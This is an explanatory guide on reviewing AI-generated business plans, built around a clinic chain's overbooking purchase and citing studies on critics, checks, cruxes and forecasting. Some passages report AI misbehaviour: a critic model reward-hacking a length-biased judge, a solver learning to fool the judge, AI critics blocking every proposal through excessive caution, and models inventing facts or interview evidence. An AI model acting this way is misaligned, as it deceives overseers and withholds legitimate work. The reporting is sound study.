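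1 + q(m − 1) − β

random attempts, so the critic can help only if q(m − 1) is greater than β. For example, a critic that finds the best of three options in 20% of rounds must waste fewer than 40% of them.

Stronger critics generally did less harm, though one with 70 billion parameters did worse than random choice on five of six datasets. The harm also mostly disappeared when the system had 250 designs to choose from and 20 attempts. Because the same model call both criticised the results and picked the next design, the experiment doesn't show whether the criticism or the choice of design caused the harm.

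Measuring every design limited the damage here, because the search never had to replace a good design with a worse one. The clinics would lack that protection. If a critic persuades the planner to rewrite the overbooking plan eight times, nobody can measure which version is best, and the last may be worse than the first. The chain should at least keep the original plan and make the planner justify each change.

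Too much criticism can also keep an organization from getting past small trials. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), AI agents ran a simulated technology company from 1990 to 2040. In one run, a dedicated group of critics set strict tests for every proposal, such as stopping unless at least three of ten support managers confirmed a problem. The company spent 50 years on small pilots and never built a product. The AI judge still gave it the highest average score for the historical period, because the scoring rewarded caution and didn't count missed opportunities. The study had only four runs, and the models had been trained on the real history, so the result is more an illustration than evidence. But a clinic chain could make the same scoring mistake if it praised its critic for every plan the critic stopped.

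### Why someone has to check the objections

A critic that earns its reward by finding faults has a reason to report them whether or not they exist. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this happen at Google DeepMind. They trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. If a share r of the judge's votes went to the solver, the critic's reward was

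1 − r.

In early experiments, the critic was rewarded for winning the judge's votes. The judge tended to favour length, and the critic learned to exploit this by writing longer and longer objections, winning almost every time.

Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem in these experiments. The judge then remained fairly accurate, and the solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The more important benefit was that the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it later fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. A critic trained to win can therefore be valuable, but the rules have to prevent it from winning by means other than valid criticism. The researchers could tell that the word limit worked because they knew the correct answers.

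The same problem can arise without any training if a manager asks a model for serious faults and it always supplies some. If a critic reports a serious fault in 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones, and 30% of plans are good, its objection lowers the chance that a plan is good only from 30% to 29%.

Now suppose the managers investigate the objections and dismiss the false ones, after which 85% of bad plans and 30% of good ones still face a serious objection. A plan with a remaining objection has a 13% chance of being good, and a plan without one has a 67% chance. The same critic's objections are much more informative once the managers have checked them.

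As with the causes listed in the pre-mortem, the managers can quickly check objections about the clinics' records and systems. They should treat a prediction that patients will leave as a risk with a probability, not as a fault the critic has found.

### What a second check adds

The check in the earlier example passed 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, which raised the chance that a plan was good from 30% to 39%. Suppose that the clinics add a second check with the same pass rates, and that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. This means that among bad plans, those that fooled the first check are no more likely than the rest to fool the second, and that the same holds for the mistakes on good plans. Then

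P(good | passes both) = (0.30 × 0.90²) / (0.30 × 0.90² + 0.70 × 0.60²) = 0.243 / 0.495 ≈ 0.49.

If the second check has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it passes every plan that the first one passed, and the chance stays at 39%. Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the second check sometimes copies the first one's verdict and otherwise judges independently:

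| How often the second check copies the first | Good plans that pass both, out of 100 plans | Bad plans that pass both, out of 100 plans | Chance that a passing plan is good | Expected result of buying the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.3 | 25.2 | 49% | $42,000 gain |
| Half the time | 25.7 | 33.6 | 43% | $10,000 loss |
| Always | 27.0 | 42.0 | 39% | $48,000 loss |

Two approvals would therefore make the purchase worthwhile if the second check were independent, but not if it copied the first more than about 39% of the time. The managers could not tell which was the case from the approvals alone.

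Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to refute it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Models from the same family are especially likely to share blind spots. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading AI judges agreed strongly partly because they belonged to the same family. Carro and colleagues gave panels of AI judges a mixture of true and false beliefs and let them discuss the debates. Panels of seven identical models were no more accurate than panels of three. When three identical models had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven that drew on different models improved from 58% to 64% during the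 discussion, though the judges were also assigned different personalities, which may have contributed.

Combining judges' separate votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Choosing a critic from a different developer helps somewhat, but two models trained to please similar reviewers can still miss the same errors, because training is likely to leave the errors those reviewers miss. Giving the critics different evidence may help more. One could read the plan and the accounts, while the other reads patients' complaints and the booking records and estimates how much overbooking would help before it sees the planner's forecast. Neither should see the other's verdict until both have finished.

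## Finding and testing the assumptions a plan rests on

Reviewers usually criticize what a plan contains, but a plan can also fail because of something its writer left out. The overbooking plan gives figures for waste, price and expected gain. It leaves out that when two patients arrive for the same slot, one has to wait. If enough of those waiting patients leave, the plan will fail even if its figures for waste and price are right.

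### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding such gaps while helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, which works poorly in very uncertain times such as the end of the Cold War. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan instead and take it through five steps:

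1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan depends on, and it is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Work out which of them could fail during the period the plan covers, and what events would make them fail.
3. Choose signposts, meaning events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold.
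5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book on the same method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps using the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge. Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and recommends concentrating on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

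The hardest part is finding assumptions that nobody has stated. Dewar suggests giving outsiders the list and telling them that it has all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which prompts them to add something that seems obvious. A plan can also create new assumptions. In one of the book's examples, a company responds to a competitor's cheaper factory by rebuilding its own, and now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. The clinics would similarly depend on the software vendor staying in business.

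Intelligence analysts use an exercise called a key assumptions check. They write down their main conclusion, list the stated and unstated premises it needs, and ask why they believe each one and what would make it false. They then sort the premises into solid, correct with caveats, and unsupported, and the unsupported ones become questions to investigate.

The evidence that assumption-based planning improves results is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years would prove little without a rival plan to compare it with. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, the method's developers told a manufacturer's head of planning that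 the company's plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar helped develop the method, and he describes its successes without counting the assumptions it missed.

### Will double-booked patients wait?

For the overbooking plan, part of the list might look like this:

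| Assumption | Does the plan state it? | Does the plan depend on it? | Could it fail within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' absences leave 18% of slots empty | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the figure includes slots that other patients filled |
| When two patients come for one slot, the second will wait | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers will pay the usual rate for the extra visits | No | Yes | Possibly |
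| People will still need doctors | No | Yes | No |
| The vendor will add a better dashboard | Yes | No | Yes |

The managers can ignore the last two rows. The plan depends on people needing doctors, but that isn't in doubt. The assumption about the dashboard is uncertain, but the plan would hardly suffer if it were wrong.

"Patients will wait" is too vague to test, so the managers need to work out how many have to wait. Suppose the software double-books 16 of every 100 slots, and the original patient stays away from half of them. That recovers the 8 slots the planner promised. In the other 8, both patients come. Suppose also that each patient who walks out would have made two more visits that year, and that nobody else takes those slots. If a share L of the second patients walks out, the chain's net gain per 100 slots is

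8 − (8 × L × 2).

The software breaks even at about 3.6 slots per 100, so it loses money if more than 28% of these patients won't wait. The plan therefore assumes that at least 72% will.

The chain can test this before buying anything, because its doctors already run late on some days. Reception records may show how many patients left when the wait passed 20 minutes. More might leave under the plan, since patients may forgive a delay caused by an emergency more readily than one caused by deliberate double-booking. A pilot would test this more directly.

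If the managers go ahead, walkouts passing 20% in any month would be a useful signpost, because the managers would still have some time to react. Telling patients when they book that they may have to wait would be a shaping action. A contract that lets the chain cancel after three months would be a hedge.

### Asking a model for its own cruxes

It would be quicker to ask the planner which uncertain questions its recommendation depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer that. It defines a crux as a question that a model answers differently across repeated attempts at the same problem, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Readers therefore can't identify the cruxes from a single attempt, because it doesn't show what the model would have assumed on another.

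They compared three ways to find cruxes:

- **In advance.** A model names the questions on which it expects forecasts to disagree, before seeing any of them.
- **From one forecast.** A model reads one finished forecast, picked at random, and extracts its cruxes.
- **From many forecasts.** A model reads two forecasts at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides. It does this for every pair.

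The forecasts covered 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. Each Metaculus event received 30 forecasts, except one that lost a forecast to a storage error, and each forecast drew on its own web searches. For the basketball games, the researchers limited the evidence to three scouting reports on each team. Each forecast used a different pairing of one report per team, which gave nine forecasts per game. The model that named cruxes in advance was given all the reports.

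For a possible Frontier Airlines bankruptcy filing, the model generated a question in advance about whether Frontier would keep enough cash and borrowing capacity. The forecasts differed on other things, such as how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy mattered. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the question generated in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game, a number someone could look up.

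The researchers compared two lists by taking up to 25 cruxes from each, pooling them and grouping those that meant nearly the same thing. Two cruxes matched if settling one would settle the other. The researchers measured overlap as the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

Some groups would be mixed by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of c cruxes is mixed after a shuffle with probability

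1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. That is 51% for a group of two and 77% for a group of three. A group of one can never be mixed.

| Compared with the cruxes from many forecasts | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Read from one forecast, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
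| Read from one forecast, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance overlapped with the actual disagreements less than the shuffled lists did in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The shuffle only redistributes the same cruxes, so it shows how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same source, not how many cruxes random guesses would have found. The actual overlap was well below that level, which means that the two methods produce cruxes about systematically different things.

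Reading one forecast worked better than asking in advance but still missed many cruxes. In the basketball games, it found 28.6% of the cruxes that came from many forecasts, against 37.8% after shuffling. Its advantage may be partly due to wording, because the researchers kept its instructions as close as possible to those for comparing pairs.

The instructions for naming cruxes in advance were broader, which could explain some of the gap. Asking for more specific cruxes shrank the gap in the basketball games from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because shuffled lists then overlapped less. The overlap itself stayed at about 17%. For the Metaculus events, the model naming cruxes in advance also hadn't seen the search results, but that can't explain the gap in the basketball games, where it had all the evidence.

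The gap persisted with three other model families, and models were at best slightly better at predicting their own disagreements than another model's. But most of the forecasts came from small GPT models, and stronger models may predict their own disagreements better.

### What it costs to compare many answers

The method needs a model to write one text for each forecast and one for each pair of forecasts, so nine forecasts require 45 texts (9 + 36) and thirty require 465 (30 + 435). Many of the pairs produce the same cruxes in different words. In the basketball games, nine forecasts produced about 160 cruxes, but a median of only 28 remained after the researchers grouped the paraphrases. The number of distinct cruxes in these games was still rising at nine forecasts, while for the Metaculus events it seemed to level off at about five forecasts.

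Grouping the paraphrases could take the most computing, because every crux has to be compared with every other. Reber and colleagues used a reranker, a model that scores how well two passages match without generating text. It did all the matching for the main comparison in 6.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They estimate that using an ordinary model as judge would have taken 86 times as much computing.

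The clinic chain could afford this method for a $400,000 purchase, but would need to adapt it. Two forecasts can be compared by the probabilities they end in, but plans don't end in a probability, and Reber and colleagues leave open how to find a plan's cruxes. The managers could get probabilities to compare by running the planner nine times and asking each time for the chance that the software will cut waste to 10%.

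They would also have to decide which cruxes matter, because the study counts them all equally. The study did not test whether seeing the cruxes helps people make better decisions.

### Assumptions that every answer shares

Comparing answers can't reveal an assumption that all of them make. If every forecast had assumed that Frontier had plenty of cash, the method would not have listed Frontier's cash as a crux, even if that assumption was doubtful. If all nine versions of the overbooking plan assume that patients will wait, the comparison will show disagreements about the software's accuracy but miss the assumption most likely to make the plan fail. The managers therefore still need to make their own list of assumptions.

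The person asking for a plan can introduce a false assumption in the request. Suppose a manager writes, "Our patients forget their appointments. How do we fill the empty slots?" If the real problem is a six-week wait for appointments, every version of the plan may repeat the manager's mistake.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often models notice a faulty premise when they aren't prompted to look for one. It tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, books, sports products and local businesses. Some requests left out necessary information, some contradicted the data, some relied on facts that the data didn't include, and others asked for something the system couldn't or shouldn't do. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points. The data don't include type size, but a model that misses this recommends a book anyway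 and invents the size.

On average, the models noticed the problem in 51.5% of cases. Two older Llama models lowered the average, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed it in only 60.0%. Noticing was the main difficulty, since models that noticed a problem could usually say what it was. They did worst when a request left out something necessary, which is an easy mistake to make when asking for a plan.

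These figures may not carry over to plans, where a model has more room to ask questions and the user's mistake may be harder to see. The detection rate also covers only flawed requests, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Still, the managers can easily ask the planner to list and question the premises in their request before it writes the plan. They could also run it several times without giving their own diagnosis, to see whether it still identifies forgetfulness as the cause.

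### How much an answer is worth

The managers may end up with 30 open questions and time to investigate three. Value of information helps them choose, by comparing how uncertain they are now with how uncertain they expect to be once they know the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no forecast by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

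where p is the forecast probability. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, like a coin toss, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The value of a question is then

value = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀),

where q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts after a yes and a no.

Suppose the managers give the overbooking plan a 50% chance of success, which is 1 bit of entropy, and think a question about it is equally likely to be answered yes or no. If the answer would move their forecast to 80% or 20%, the entropy would fall to 0.722 bits either way, so the question is worth 0.278 bits. If the answer would move it only to 55% or 45%, the entropy would fall to 0.993 bits, and the question is worth about 0.007 bits. Moving the forecast six times as far therefore makes the question worth nearly 40 times as much.

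Bits measure what the managers learn about the outcome, not whether it changes what they do. They should buy the software only if its chance of success is above the break-even point of 44%:

| Forecast now | Forecast after a yes or a no | Value in bits | Value in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% or 20% | 0.278 | $110,000 |
| 50% | 55% or 45% | 0.007 | $0 |
| 70% | 95% or 45% | 0.242 | $0 |

In the first row, buying without an answer is worth $50,000 on average. With the answer, the managers buy only at 80%, where the expected gain is $320,000. That happens half the time, so the average rises to $160,000, and learning the answer is worth the difference of $110,000. In the other two rows, they would buy whatever the answer, so they shouldn't pay to learn it. The question in the last row is informative but isn't a crux for this decision.

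Finding out whether patients will wait could easily be worth paying for. After passing one check, the plan had a 39% chance of success. Suppose that chance would rise to 60% if the managers learned that patients will wait and fall to 10% if they learned that patients won't. These estimates are consistent only if the managers put the chance that patients will wait at 58%, because 0.58 × 60% + 0.42 × 10% = 39%. If they put it at 90%, one of their other estimates must be wrong.

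At 39%, the managers should reject the plan. At 60%, buying is worth $140,000, so a reliable answer is worth 0.58 × $140,000, or about $81,000. Spending a few days on reception records would cost far less, but inconclusive records would also be worth less.

### How well models choose questions

CruxBench tests whether models can find valuable questions, using 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Eight models each received up to ten news articles about an event and proposed one crux, a question that should be settled within a 30-day window. Another model later determined when news reports settled it. Dai and colleagues then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, treating the price as the probability of the event.

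A market reveals only what happened after the actual answer, not what would have happened after the other one. The benchmark therefore scores each price change with a formula that, on average over many questions, gives the same result as the value of information:

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p)),

where p is the price before and p′ the price after. A rise from 50% to 80% again scores 0.278 bits.

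Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits. A crux settled at a random hour in the window would have averaged 0.007 bits, because prices move all the time. A score of 0.016 bits is like a move from 50% to about 57% or 43%, and 0.007 bits is like a move from 50% to 55% or 45%. Choosing the highest-scoring hour in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, although no model could be expected to foresee all of those moves.

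Of the eight models tested, only Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.014) and GPT-5.4 (0.013) beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. Dai and colleagues didn't correct for testing eight models, so the evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is weaker than it looks. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with general ability across the eight.

Small differences in wording had a large effect on a question's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved when police arrested two people, so Opus's question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when the price already reflected the news, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. For the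 clinics, "Do patients complain about waiting?" may similarly be less useful than "Do more than 28% leave?"

The scores are noisy because other news can move a price on the same day, but they do seem to reflect something useful. When three other models were given the outcomes of Opus's cruxes, their average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But the managers can learn little from this about how well a model finds the cruxes of a plan. No market will price the clinics' missed appointments either, so the managers would have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

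### Where the evidence came from

Suppose the planner supports its plan with a summary of 40 patient interviews, in which most patients say they would wait 20 minutes. Before using the summary, the managers need to know who conducted the interviews, with whom and how, because an AI system can write a convincing summary of interviews that never took place.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank saw a milder version of this problem in a Stanford course where student teams test business ideas by interviewing more than 100 potential customers and other interested people over ten weeks. In *Lean LaunchPad*, a series of posts that began in September 2026, he describes how all eight teams arrived in the spring with finished-looking products built with AI. Previous classes would have needed most of the course to get that far, and the teachers were delighted at first.

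The teams learned less than earlier classes. Students turned to AI instead of customers for insights and assumed its answers were correct. When they met customers, they showed them the product and collected compliments instead of asking about the customers' problems. They let AI summarise the interviews and missed things customers had said. Earlier teams had changed direction three or four times, but these teams did so late or not at all. Blank calls the result "evidence theater".

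Neely (2026) gives a much stronger version of the story in *Steve Blank AI slop in business cases*, writing that the students used AI to generate the interviews. Blank's posts don't say that. The eight teams spoke to 978 people that spring, and although Blank says students pad their interview counts, he doesn't blame AI for it in the posts. Some teams did create synthetic users (AI models playing customers), but they compared them with real customer data. So real interviews can also mislead if a team uses them badly.

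Blank (2026) concludes in *AI Killed the MVP* that an early product is no longer reliable evidence that a team understands its customers. The new course will still allow synthetic interviews, but teams must report them separately from in-person or online interviews and check them against what real people say. Students must record their interviews with permission, label work done by AI and be able to explain their evidence without opening a laptop. Blank's account has no comparison group, and the new rules are untested.

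Neely, who advises companies on technology, argues that boards should give no weight at all to a claim of customer support that they can't trace to identifiable human conversations. Whether that is too strict depends on how likely the evidence is to be invented. Suppose that 30% of plans are good, that real interviews would look favourable for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and that invented interviews always look favourable:

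| Chance that the interviews are invented | Good plans with favourable interviews | Bad plans with favourable interviews | Chance that a plan with favourable interviews is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

As Neely says, interviews that are certainly invented provide no evidence. If they are as likely to be real as invented, they provide some evidence, but not enough to reach the 44% that the clinics need. If the managers confirm that the interviews are real, the same summary justifies the purchase.

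Reviewers could ask for the interview recordings and call a few of the patients. They could also require the planner to mark every figure as measured by the clinics, reported by a named source or estimated by the model, and then trace the figures the decision depends on. Even if the interviews are real, they only show what patients say they would do, so records of who left when a doctor ran late would be better evidence of whether patients will wait.

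## Comparing the plan with alternatives and with past cases

Even if patients are willing to wait, the overbooking software could be the wrong purchase, because something cheaper might work nearly as well. A manager who reads only one plan will tend to judge it by how good it sounds, and a planner trained on people's approval has probably learned to make it sound good. A manager who compares the plan with alternatives also has to judge whether it is the better option.

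### A fair comparison for the clinics

Asking the planner to add a section on alternatives isn't enough. It might write 20 pages about overbooking and one paragraph about why text-message reminders would fail. The managers could make the comparison fairer by following five rules:

1. Include making no change and at least one cheap, simple option, such as the reminders.
2. Agree on the criteria before reading about any option, so that nobody can pick criteria to suit a favourite. The clinics might use the net gain over 12 months, the loss if the option fails and the effect on waiting times.
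3. Have someone other than the planner describe every option in the same format, at the same length and in the same detail.
4. Remove anything that reveals which option the planner prefers.
5. Judge the options in one order and then in the reverse order. If the verdict changes, treat it as a tie.

Making no change needs a forecast too, because missed visits may rise or fall by themselves.

Suppose waste would stay at 18% without changes, reminders would cost $30,000 and cut it to 12%, and the software would cut it to 10%, as the planner says. Using both would cut it only to 9%, because reminders leave fewer empty slots for the software to fill. At the planner's valuation, each percentage point of waste avoided is worth $112,500.

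| Option | Waste after a year | Gain before costs | Cost | Net gain if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reminders | 12% | $675,000 | $30,000 | $645,000 |
| Software | 10% | $900,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | 9% | $1,012,500 | $430,000 | $582,500 |

A manager who looked only at the software plan would see a net gain of $500,000. The table shows that reminders would earn more, even if the software does everything the planner promises. Adding the software to the reminders would cost $400,000 and recover another three points, worth $337,500.

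Accounting for the risk of failure widens the difference. At a 50% chance of success, the software's expected gain is $50,000. Reminders would have a higher expected gain if their chance of working were above 12%.

### How models rank strategies

The managers could ask a language model to judge the options, but its choice may depend on the order in which it reads them. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, using two sets of 60 business models (descriptions of how a company would make money). AI generated one set, and the other came from a competition. Language models read two business models from the same industry and chose the one they judged more likely to succeed.

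*The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent model on the AI-generated set, choosing the same business in both orders 80.9% of the time. On the competition entries, GPT-3.5 did so only 29.9% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. For most pairs, GPT-3.5 chose the same position, first or second, in both orders, whichever business was there.

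Combining many judgements worked better. The researchers pooled the choices of models from five developers, using several prompts and roles such as founder or investor. The pooled results correlated with those of human experts at about 0.67 in both sets. Increasing the number of judgements helped more than increasing their variety.

The pooled judgements were less reliable at identifying the best business. They matched the experts' choice in five of ten industries for the AI-generated set and four of ten for the competition entries. Human non-experts matched it in two of ten for the AI-generated set. A pooled ranking could help the clinics make a shortlist, but they shouldn't buy the top-ranked option without checking it further. The experts may also have been wrong, and the study measured only agreement with them, not how the businesses fared.

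In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared language models' rankings of projects with the actual results. They took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay for products before they exist, and asked 19 models which would raise the most.

The researchers followed several of the rules for a fair comparison. Each project had a standard summary of about 500 words that omitted its name, the amount raised so far and any public comments. Each model judged all 435 possible pairs in both orders, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. A group of 346 people with management experience divided up the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

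| Judge | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| The worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model clearly beat the managers' combined ranking (p = 0.001), but with only 30 projects, its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates how good that model is, although most of the GPT-5 versions did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group despite doing well on common benchmarks, so a manager could not have relied on a model's general reputation.

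Kickstarter may also be an unusually favourable test. Backers decide by reading a description, so a model that can tell what sounds appealing has a good chance of predicting what they will fund. The overbooking software, by contrast, has to work with patients who never read the plan.

Unlike Doshi and colleagues, Csaszar and colleagues found that combining judges didn't beat the best single model. One likely reason is that each model's ranking already combined 870 judgements. Models from the same family also tended to agree. The rankings from the GPT-5 models, except the smallest, correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, so averaging them could correct few errors.

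### When one model supplies all the options

Even a fair comparison is of little use if the options are all variations on the same idea. This may happen when they all come from one model, as a study of strategic advice suggests. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies. They posed seven such choices:

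- exploring new markets or making the most of the existing business
- central or local control
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing with rivals or collaborating with them
- radical or gradual innovation
- offering something distinctive or a standard product at low cost
- replacing workers with technology or using it to help them.

The researchers asked each model the questions 50 times. Almost all the models strongly preferred distinctive products, long-term performance and using technology to help workers. They differed substantially only on the choice between new markets and the existing business. The researchers call this preference for fashionable ideas "trendslop" and attribute it to the business writing that models learn from, though their experiments didn't test that explanation.

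They then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT alone with different prompts, such as asking for pros and cons or promising a reward for success. For two of the seven choices (distinctive products and helping workers), no change to the prompt lowered the share of fashionable answers by as much as 2%. For the other five, the answers moved by 22% on average, mostly because of the order in which the options were listed. Reversing that order made the fashionable answer 19% less likely.

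In another set of more than 15,000 trials, they gave ChatGPT varying amounts of detail about the company. The companies ranged from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm. On average, the added detail changed the share of fashionable answers by just 11%, and it sometimes increased that share.

Nobody carried out any of the strategies, so the study doesn't show that the advice was bad. Giving the same answer every time isn't necessarily a mistake. If investing for the long term were right for 70% of companies, an adviser who knew nothing else about a company should recommend it every time, not 70% of the time. The trials with added context are better evidence of a problem, since good advice should depend on the company. But the researchers had no independent way of knowing which answer was right for each company. Their examples of Walmart and Costco, which succeeded through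 low costs, show that the fashionable answer can be wrong but not how often it is.

The evidence about context is mixed. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a pilot study with 240 runs on two models, in which specific information about the organisation made GPT-4o reverse its recommendation. The pilot was small and used different models, so it doesn't refute the larger study, but the effect of context may depend on the model and on what the user tells it.

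The clinics should therefore check how different their options are. If they ask for five alternatives to overbooking, the planner might suggest a patient app, a chatbot, personalised messages, a loyalty scheme and a tool that predicts who will be absent. All five add technology, and most are based on the assumption that patients miss appointments because they forget or don't care. If the problem is the six-week wait, all five could fail. The list would also leave out less fashionable ideas, such as shortening the wait or keeping some slots free for same-day visits.

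Asking a different developer's model may not help much, because the seven models tended to recommend similar options. The managers could get at least one option from a receptionist and another from a chain that has already reduced its missed visits. They could also ask the model for the strongest case for the option it tends to reject, as Romasanta and colleagues advise.

When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended doing both things, which the researchers call the "hybrid trap". A combination can be the right choice, but it needs its own row in the comparison. In the clinics' table, buying both the software and the reminders earns $62,500 less than the reminders alone.

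### What happened to similar plans

The clinics' table is only as reliable as its forecasts, and the 10% figure for the software came from the planner. Reviewers can check that figure against how similar plans turned out.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned from his own work the value of comparing a plan with past cases, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts. He belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

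The members' estimates took what Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the plan. The outside view starts from the results of similar plans. Kahneman and Tversky described this approach in 1979, and Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later presented it to business executives. Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for large construction projects, known as reference-class forecasting:

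1. Choose a group of similar past projects, called the reference class.
2. Find out how their results were distributed, such as how many went over budget and by how much.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, in a 2004 review of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for unexpected costs and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers, from the engineering firm Ove Arup, looked instead at how far past rail projects had exceeded their budgets. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the reference class contained 46 comparable projects.

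| Chance of staying within budget | Addition to the basic cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 80% | 57% | £400 million |

By this standard, the promoters' £320 million had less than an even chance of being enough. The government's guidance allowed a smaller addition for projects with strong evidence of better risk control, but the reviewers found that evidence weak in this case. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments at this stage can reintroduce optimism unless they rest on objective evidence.

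For the clinics, a simple way to make the adjustment is

forecast = class average + r × (planner's forecast − class average),

where r is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the planner's past forecasts have matched results. If nobody knows, r should be low. Suppose that overbooking software has reduced waste by an average of 3 points at similar clinics, and that r is 0.2. The planner's forecast of 8 points then becomes 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 points, worth $450,000, so the software barely covers its price.

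The managers should adjust the forecast for reminders in the same way. If reminders have reduced waste by an average of 4 points elsewhere, the forecast of 6 points becomes 4.4. A reduction of that size is worth $495,000, for a net gain of $465,000, compared with $50,000 for the software.

### Does looking at past cases improve forecasts?

The UK Treasury made reference-class forecasting compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with the Treasury's earlier review of 50 public projects. The average cost overrun was 38% in the earlier group and 5% in the later one. Of the later projects, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. Of 68 similar projects in the United States that used a different forecasting method, 53% finished within budget, against a target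 of 70%.

This is encouraging, but the two UK groups weren't closely matched, because the earlier review covered public procurement in general, not just transport. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which were probably some of the worst. Bigger budgets are easier to keep to, so a smaller overrun means the forecast was more realistic, not that the project was cheaper or more worthwhile. Park notes that generous budgets may even encourage spending.

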